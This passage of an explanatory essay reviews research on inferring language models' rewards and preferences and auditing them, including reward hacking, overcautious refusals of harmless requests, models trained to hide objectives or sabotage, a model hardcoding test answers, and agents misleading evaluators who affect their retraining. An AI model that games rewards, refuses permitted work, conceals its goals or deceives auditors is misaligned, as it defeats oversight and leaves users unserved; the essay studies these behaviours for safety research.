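A distribution can show where the estimate is unreliable. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether uncertainty about each response's reward could identify the altered prompts. The response to an altered prompt had higher uncertainty than the response to an unaltered one in 86 to 88 per cent of comparisons. The toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance on the same task, at 55 to 58 per cent.

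They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about the reward and a response's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the formula. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty in the weights matters more the further the features are from their average, so the variance has to grow with distance. The uncertainty estimate is therefore useful for identifying unfamiliar text, but it can't detect when the estimated reward for familiar text is wrong despite low uncertainty.

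### Retraining with the recovered reward

Finally, Bou and colleagues trained the base model on the recovered rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the original reward. With the reward from round one, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but don't continue the sentence. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted.

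That failure shows why retraining is a harder test than ranking. The pairs contain only text that the base and trained models wrote, and hardly any of it was broken in this way. Training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, so the model produces responses that the fitted reward was never checked on.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, describes a fitting procedure that gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward misranks or scores almost equally. The researchers tested it on four models with at most 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs for each. A model retrained on the resulting reward wrote toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4 per cent for the original reward.

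Patel and colleagues also measured how far each recovered reward was from the original, after removing differences of scale and level. The version that classified toxic text best had a distance of 0.82, worse than the 0.71 of the standard method it was based on, although they write in the paper's text that it had the lowest error. The closest version, at 0.63, used the true toxicity labels, which an auditor would not usually have, to find its mistakes. Their proof that the method reduces ambiguity shows only that stricter conditions leave fewer possible rewards, not that the true reward is among those left.

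### Contrastive recovery

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, found a way to estimate the log-ratio from samples alone, without access to either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the base model, shuffle them, and train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. Suppose the responses are $y_0,\dots,y_4$. If response $i$ came from the trained model, the probability of the whole set is

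$$\pi(y_i|x)\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_0(y_j|x) = \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_0(y_i|x)}\prod_{j}\pi_0(y_j|x)$$

The last product is the same whichever response came from the trained model, so it cancels when we compare the five possibilities. By the formula for the best policy, the remaining ratio is proportional to $\exp(R(x,y_i)/\beta)$. The constant of proportionality depends only on the prompt, so it cancels too. The probability that response $i$ came from the trained model is therefore a softmax over the five rewards, each divided by $\beta$. With one base response instead of four, this is the same kind of formula that Bou and colleagues used.

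Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The reward recovered from 50,000 sets of responses agreed with the original on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89. Agreement was good among the highest-scoring responses, where reward hacking is most likely, and the top tenth under the two rewards overlapped by 89 to 93 per cent.

They then trained the base model on the recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the original trained model. The retrained model won 46 to 49 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean that GPT-4 chose the two models' responses equally often.

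### Breaking the reward into features

The recovered reward is itself a neural network, so an auditor can't simply read it. Beigi and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the reward network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. The last step of the reward network is linear, so the score becomes a sum

$$R(x,y) \approx c + \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)$$

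where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the response and $\omega_i$ is how much the reward increases with it. To find the features behind reward hacking, they take a few hundred known examples of it. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on these examples by at least two standard deviations more than it usually does.

They tried this on three kinds of reward hacking. In the first, a model exploited the gap between an imperfect reward and a known better one. In the second, a model padded its answers because longer answers got more reward. In the third, a model refused harmless requests because cautious answers got more reward. The table shows how often each score ranked a hacked response above a normal one.

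| Kind of hacking | Total from flagged features | Reward the model was trained on | Simple rule for that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect reward | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| Padding | 88% | 68% | 79% |
| Excessive caution | 86% | 71% | 63% |

The method flagged 22 features for padding. A language model summarised the text that activated each one, and the summaries fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. Beigi and colleagues also trained the overcautious model further, with a penalty on its flagged features. Its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while it still refused about 91 per cent of harmful ones. This suggests that flagged features affect the model's behaviour.

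The method can locate the features of a kind of hacking only if the auditor already has examples of it, so its good detection scores do not measure how well it would work on a hack that nobody had noticed. The features also belong to the network that Beigi and colleagues trained to imitate the reward. They describe a pattern in the language model's responses, and the language model may not contain anything that corresponds to them.

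### Similar rankings from different rewards

Most of the reported figures measure how well the recovered reward ranks responses. Two rewards can rank every response identically and still lead to different behaviour in models trained on them. Suppose the original reward scores three responses 0, 1 and 10, and the recovered one scores them 0, 1 and 2. If the base model writes all three equally often and $\beta$ is 1, a model trained fully on the original reward writes the best response 99.98 per cent of the time, while one trained fully on the recovered reward writes it 67 per cent of the time.

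Retraining is sensitive to such differences, so the close match Beigi and colleagues found is better evidence than the rankings. However, a reward can be useful for training without being the original. The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of responses over another without first fitting a separate reward. When the preferred set was the trained model's responses, this method reproduced that model's behaviour slightly better than the recovered reward did, winning 49.6 per cent of comparisons against 48.1 per cent. An analyst can therefore copy the behaviour closely without an explicit account of the reward.

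Even a perfect reconstruction of the training reward might not describe what the model learned to pursue, as the CoinRun agents showed. If a recovered reward differs from the original, the analyst may have estimated it badly, or the model may have learned something else. Researchers with access to both models' probabilities can distinguish the two cases by comparing the exact log-ratios with the original reward.

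All of these studies use much smaller models and simpler tasks than those of frontier systems. The largest model has 8 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues list models above 70 billion as future work. Each experiment uses one reward for single responses, mostly a toxicity score, which a simple classifier can already estimate from the text. Frontier models are trained on many rewards in several stages and carry out long tasks with tools. Outsiders seldom have access to the version of the model from before each stage.

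### Audits with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and others, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective by any means available. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a repeatable version with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than the models in the reward studies. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded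 if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which had another language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents describing the behaviour to 22.2 per cent for models trained on example conversations and more thoroughly trained not to confess.

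Investigators often failed because they didn't think of the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads the model's internal activity showed features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Structural estimation has the same weakness when the analyst has to list the candidate objectives. A reward recovered from the text might suggest candidates that an investigator would miss, and the analyst can fit one without knowing the answer in advance.

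AuditBench can't yet fully test whether a reward can be recovered from a model's text. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with example conversations and documents, so there is no true reward to compare with an estimate. Researchers could plant them with a reward instead. They might train some copies of a model on an ordinary helpfulness reward and others on the same reward plus a bonus of known size for self-promotion, without telling the analysts which are which. The analysts would then have to determine whether each copy was trained with the bonus and, if so, how large it was relative to the helpfulness reward. This is more than an investigator has to do to succeed in AuditBench.

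The copies without the bonus would show how often a method finds objectives that aren't there. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls in a test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The sabotage models had no training in concealment, so this was an easier test than AuditBench.

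The choice of prompts would matter as much as the method. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who claim to work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An analyst who compared its responses with the base model's on ordinary prompts would recover a reward that misses this behaviour, because it would not appear in the data. The most successful tool for this model made it write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what kind of prompt to try next.

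## Does it predict behaviour better than simpler behavioural metrics?

Structural estimation is worth its extra assumptions only if it helps developers predict what a model will do in a new job. In AuditBench, by contrast, an investigator succeeds by naming what a model already does.

A fair test fits the structural model and the simpler metrics to the same observed choices, changes the agent's incentives, and scores each on how well it predicts the agent's new choices. Suppose the delivery robot takes the lift in 69 per cent of runs, and the developer then leaves a second parcel for the desk. The simplest metric, the past rate, still predicts 69 per cent, while the estimated reward predicts 45 per cent because the desk is now worth more. The 45 per cent prediction is right if the robot values deliveries, and the 69 per cent prediction is right if it just has a habit of taking the lift about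 seven times in ten. About 40 runs in the changed building should favour the right prediction by 100 to 1.

A useful test has to change the incentives, because otherwise, with plenty of data, a structural model can at best reproduce the observed rates. It also has to compare the model with strong simpler metrics. A structural model can easily outperform a past rate once rewards change, but if rewards varied in the original data, a regression of choices on rewards might also predict the change in behaviour. For a single choice between two options, a logistic version of that regression is the softmax rule itself, so the structural model can do better only through what it adds to that rule, such as planning, beliefs, or an objective that stays the same across tasks.

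### The argument among economists

Economists have argued about this for decades. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that experiments and natural experiments had made empirical economics more credible, and criticised structural models for relying on complicated assumptions that are hard to check. Michael Keane replied that every estimate relies on assumptions, and that structural economists at least write theirs down. An experiment measures the effect of the policy it tested, but predicting the effect of a different policy requires some theory of how people will respond, which was also the point of the Lucas critique.

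One way to test a structural model is to estimate it without using the results of an experiment, then check how well it predicts them. According to Todd and Wolpin (2023), David Wise did this in 1985 with a housing experiment that offered rent subsidies to randomly chosen families. Wise estimated a model of housing demand from the families who got no subsidy, forecast the effect on those who did, and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Few researchers did the same for about twenty years.

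The best-known later test is *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006). The PROGRESA programme paid parents if their children attended school, and a randomised experiment measured its effects. The paper estimated a model of how parents decide about schooling and family size, using only data from before the programme began. No family in that data had received the subsidy, so a regression of attendance on the subsidy was impossible. But children who attend school give up wages they could have earned, so families already faced a price for schooling, which the subsidy lowers. The model's predicted effects tracked the experimental ones.

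The Mexican study shows that a structural model can pass this test, but not how often such models do. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2019) describes one way they can fail. An analyst usually assumes that agents expect current policy to continue, even when the analyst's own estimates will help to change it. In the paper's calibrated example, firms borrow little because they expect a cut in corporate tax, which would make debt less useful to them. The analyst assumes they expect no cut, so attributes the low borrowing to the cost of bankruptcy and overestimates that cost eightfold. An AI agent that expects test results to affect its retraining or deployment could mislead an analyst in the same way. Simpler methods don't necessarily avoid this problem, as Chemla and Hennessy found a related bias when governments base policy on natural experiments.

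### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied structural estimation to medical decisions and tested the resulting forecasts. Four language models read short patient descriptions and answered questions about heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. In one conversation, each model estimated the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

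The researchers needed the probabilities because a model that diagnoses a doubtful case may think the illness likely, or may be very worried about missing it. With $p$ known, the expected costs of the three actions are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. A softmax rule turns these costs into choice probabilities, and maximum likelihood estimation finds the costs that fit best. Suppose a missed illness costs twice as much as a false alarm, and deferring costs 0.3 times as much as a false alarm. The cheapest action is then to diagnose when $p$ is above 70 per cent, rule out the illness when $p$ is below 15 per cent, and defer in between.

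Yamin and colleagues also asked the models directly what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, predicted the action the model took.

| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for the case | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
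| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs describe the behaviour of three of the models much better than the models' own reports do, but for Llama the lead over its case-by-case reports is less than one percentage point. The comparison also favours the fitted costs because the researchers scored them on the same decisions used to fit them, though this advantage is probably small with only three costs to fit.

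A more serious gap is the lack of a simple baseline. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, and such uniform decisions reveal little about how a model weighs false alarms against missed illnesses. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6 per cent of decisions about diabetes and its self-reported costs matched none. If that model deferred in nearly every diabetes case, predicting that it always defers would do about as well as the fitted costs. In other settings this kind of rule might do better, since maximum likelihood estimation does not choose costs to match as many decisions as possible.

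In the example above, the fitted costs contain the same information as two cut-offs, with the model diagnosing above 70 per cent and ruling out below 15 per cent. Both descriptions match past decisions equally well, so the costs add something only if they predict what the model does when something changes.

Yamin and colleagues tested this by stating a set of costs in the prompt and asking for new decisions. To forecast the effect, they replaced the fitted costs with the stated ones, kept the model's probabilities, and calculated how much the total cost of its decisions should fall, given which patients really had the condition. Across models, conditions and sets of costs, the predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the forecast accounts for about a third of the variation in how much the models improved.

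They also report a correlation of 0.91, but it uses costs fitted to the decisions the model made after reading the new prompt. It shows that the cost model can still describe those decisions, but these costs could not have been used to predict them because they were estimated afterwards. Much of the error in the real forecast came from models that did not fully adopt the stated costs. GPT-5's cost ratios moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

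A correlation of 0.56 shows that the method has predictive power, but a simpler forecast might do as well. A developer could score the model's old decisions under the new costs and predict the largest improvements where those decisions score worst, because there is more room to improve. This forecast requires neither fitted costs nor the model's probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues do not report how accurate it would have been.

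Their second forecast failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvements. It assumed that giving the model an accurate probability for each patient in the prompt would change only the model's beliefs. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs after the prompt, because the models now acted as if deferring had a higher cost. They did so even when the number in the prompt was their own earlier estimate, which should not change the decisions of an agent with fixed costs.

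The wording of the prompts may be partly responsible. The original prompt illustrated the answer format with a reply that deferred, while the example reply in the prompts with probabilities made a decision. Either way, an analyst who treated the fitted costs as a fixed property of the model would have made a bad forecast.

### Preferences in three dilemmas

The most complete attempt to predict choices in new situations is the Preference-Behavior Model of Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They used three games in which a player's interest can conflict with others'. In each round, the language model and a partner each get 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10.

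- In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each token returns less than one token to the contributor, but more than one to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution is too small.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number is the effort spent on extracting a shared resource, which can collapse if the players take too much.

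Choices also affect an environmental score that never adds to anyone's tokens. The partner is a program, and the prompt explains its rule, so the language model does not have to guess what the partner will do.

If $X$ is the language model's total in tokens, $Y$ the partner's total and $E$ the environmental score, the assumed utility is

$$U = \frac{w_T\,M - w_Q\,|X-Y| + w_E\,E}{10}, \qquad M = (1-\alpha)\,X + \alpha\,Y$$

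The weights $w_T$, $w_Q$ and $w_E$ measure concern for tokens, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and $w_Q$ is negative for an agent that prefers inequality. The altruism parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0 for an agent that values only its own tokens to 1 for one that values only its partner's.

A second set of parameters describes how well the agent pursues this utility. For each way of planning $r$, the probability of action $a$ is

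$$p_r(a|s) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\, q_r(s,a) + b\,R_a\big)$$

where $q_r$ is the action's value, $\lambda$ is the precision, $R_a$ is 1 if the agent took the same action in the last round, and $b$ is its tendency to repeat itself. There are two ways of planning. One considers all remaining rounds, with a discount factor that the researchers also estimate, and the other considers only the current round. The full rule mixes them and allows for lapses:

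$$P(a|s) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a|s) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a|s)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{11}$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of decisions made with the current round in mind, and $\epsilon$ is the share made by picking at random from the 11 actions. A low contribution could come from selfishness or from short-sightedness, so Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters together and report how uncertain each one is. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a unique split between preferences and mistakes.

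Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played 500 scenarios per game. The scenarios varied in length, payoffs, environmental stakes and the partner's rule. Each model played both without special instructions and with 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment and one that values its own tokens and equality.

#### Separate tests and games disagree

The same models took 15 tests, adapted mainly from research on people, in which they divided money with a passive recipient or chose between money and a donation. Models without a persona gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's payoff in these tests, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Their concern for the environment was also lower in the games than in the tests.

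The difference changes how the models are predicted to behave. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.7 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. The contributor loses 0.3 tokens and the partner gains 0.8, so an agent that cares only about tokens should contribute if its altruism is above $0.3/1.1 = 0.27$. The estimates from the separate tests predict that the models will contribute everything, while those from the games predict that they will contribute nothing.

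Abels and colleagues compared the predictions from the separate tests with what the models did in the last round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. For every model in every game, the predicted earnings were lower than the actual earnings. One possible reason is that the partner in the games is a program with a published rule, and a model may be less generous to a program than to a person. Structural estimates from one kind of task predicted behaviour in another poorly, although both fits used the same utility function.

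#### New scenarios and new games

To test prediction within a game, the researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. They compared it with four simpler versions, all of which did worse overall:

- an optimal planner with the preferences that the persona prescribed
- the same planner with a fitted precision
- the full behavioural model with the persona's preferences
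- an optimal planner with fitted preferences.

An optimal planner can be easy to beat. At the precision Abels and colleagues gave it, a planner that maximises only its own tokens loses 1,000 units of log-likelihood if the agent once picks an action worth one token less than the best one. Random guessing among 11 actions loses 2.4 for the same choice. The third comparison is more informative because both models can account for mistakes and differ only in their preferences. The fitted preferences predicted choices better in all three games, so the estimates contain information that the persona's instructions do not.

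The researchers then used parameters from one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. This is close to the test Lucas would have asked for, because the rules and incentives differ between games. The transferred model usually matched the agent's choices at least as often as the optimal planner did, although only the planner was given the persona's intended preferences. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best. Predictions of overall outcomes, such as how many tokens each side earned, were less consistent, and every transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game predicted them less well than the planner did.

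The estimated preferences were less stable from game to game. For the persona that cares only about the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma. Estimates from different games still correlate strongly across personas, but the personas differ so much that even rough estimates would rank them almost correctly. Distinguishing two ordinary models without personas would be a harder test.

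None of the four rivals is a simple behavioural metric, such as the distribution of choices in the other scenarios or a rule that the agent repeats its last action. The paper's methods section mentions "simple choice baselines", but neither the paper nor its supplement reports results for them. The study therefore shows that modelling the agent's mistakes improves a structural model, but not whether the structural model predicts behaviour better than a simple metric.

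Behavioural averages are harder to apply when the game changes. An average contribution of three tokens doesn't give a definite prediction of how much effort the same agent will spend on extracting a resource, whereas a utility function applies to both choices. But a simple rule can also apply across games. The models without personas seemed to care almost entirely about their own tokens, so the rule "it takes whatever earns it the most" might have predicted much of what they did.

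### Preferences that do not work as incentives

All of these predictions concern choices from a menu. Researchers have also estimated utilities from much broader choices and asked whether those utilities affect how hard a model works.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. They assumed that the utility of outcome $i$ varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The probability that the model prefers $i$ to $j$ is then

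$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome 76 per cent of the time. This is a random utility model with normal shocks in place of McFadden's Gumbel shocks. It scores each outcome separately, without explaining the scores by anything the outcomes have in common.

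Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this procedure with seven language models. The outcomes were policies and saving various numbers of animals or of people from particular countries and religions. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and type of outcome.

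Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, that outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two entries without seeing the prizes. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 of these comparisons, and ran the same kind of contest with other changes to the prompt.

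| First version | Second version | Judges preferred the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred prizes made almost no difference to the quality of the models' work, and the interval allows for an effect of only a few percentage points. The models could have written better, since an appeal for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Prizes with a larger gap in utility had no larger effect. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition without a prize, and letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not change the result.

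Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way do not motivate the models. But their experiment shows only that the fitted utilities and the test's other assumptions cannot all be right. A prize gives an agent a reason to work harder only if it believes that better work will bring the prize about. A model with the fitted utilities could still ignore the offer if it doubted that the sponsor existed. The models' response to the harmful prizes shows that they took some notice of the text, but it might reflect trained reluctance to help with harmful causes rather than a belief about consequences.

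This failure doesn't favour simpler metrics either. Counting how often each outcome won its comparisons would have ranked the prizes in much the same way and led to the same wrong forecast about effort. Both methods did predict further choices of the same kind well, and behaviour closer to the original choices may be easier to forecast. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

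### Matching outcomes or matching weights

When the goal is for a model to imitate people, developers can check whether its decisions match theirs or, as Qi and colleagues propose, whether the weights behind the decisions do. Qi and colleagues asked five language models to play each of 4,307 respondents to an American survey and divide the day between work, leisure, sleep and other activities. In their model of choice, person $i$ with characteristics $X_i$ spends a share of the day on activity $j$ equal to

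$$s_{ij} = \frac{\theta_j\cdot X_i}{\sum_k \theta_k\cdot X_i}$$

The comparison found differences that an overall match rate would hide. For people who live with a spouse, the estimated weight on work was −0.236 in the survey and 0.046 for GPT-4o. But a table of average working hours for married and single people could also reveal this kind of difference, without a utility function.

The case for the weights therefore depends on the claim that they are more stable. When Qi and colleagues changed the mix of people in the data, the weights moved 1.7 to 5 times less, relative to their size, than the coefficients of an ordinary regression. But an estimate can be stable without being accurate, since one that ignored the data would never change. The test also did not change anyone's incentives, because every person still had the same 24 hours and the same options. The researchers did not use either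 method to predict new choices.

The published formula also implies that nobody spends any time on "other activities", although the people in the survey spent an average of 349 minutes a day on them. This is because Qi and colleagues set all the weights for those activities to zero, to give the remaining weights a fixed reference point. The estimates may come from a slightly different formula, such as a softmax, in which a zero weight does not imply zero time. A regression can also be wrong, but its coefficients do not depend on a theory of what people are maximising.

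### When a simple rate is enough

A developer who will use an agent under the conditions it was tested in has little reason to estimate its objective. If the agent deletes the wrong file in 50 of 1,000 test tasks, its estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That estimate holds whether the agent is careless, short-sighted or pursuing a different objective. It assumes only that the tasks are representative and that the agent behaves the same way in deployment.

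Rates also need less data and computation. For their structural estimates, Abels and colleagues planned 1,400 plays of each game for every combination of model and persona, a total of 315,000. A developer who wanted to know only how often a model contributes could use far fewer. Rates are also easier to check, because anyone can recount the choices, while checking a structural estimate means examining the utility function, the choice rule and the assumed beliefs.

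Developers can also test many new conditions directly. Wolpin and Todd needed a model because economists cannot try every subsidy on the same families. To see how an agent responds to a higher reward, a developer can often raise the reward in a simulator and measure the agent's behaviour again. If Yamin and colleagues had only wanted to know what the models would do when told the costs, they could have looked at the new decisions without forecasting them.

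Direct testing becomes impractical when there are many conditions. Six features with five levels each make 15,625 situations, and 100 runs in each would take about 1.6 million runs. The developer then has to test a sample and extrapolate with a structural model or a regression. Other conditions cannot be tested at all, because creating them would be dangerous or because the agent would recognise an imitation. A structural model can at least predict behaviour in them, although the bounds of Bellot and colleagues limit how far anyone can trust those predictions when the agent's beliefs are unknown.

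Researchers could settle this question for AI agents without much difficulty. In the medical task, they could state various costs of deferral in the prompts, fit each method without the highest costs, and record its predictions for those costs before testing the model on them. They should compare the fitted costs with at least the model's most common decision, a regression on its probabilities and the stated costs, a flexible machine-learning predictor, and the model's own forecast of what it would do. Abels and colleagues may not need new experiments, because they could score simple baselines on the choices they have already collected. Agents that work for hours with software tools would need a new study, since Yamin, Abels, Zhou and their co-authors tested only single answers, short pieces of writing and games of at most five rounds.
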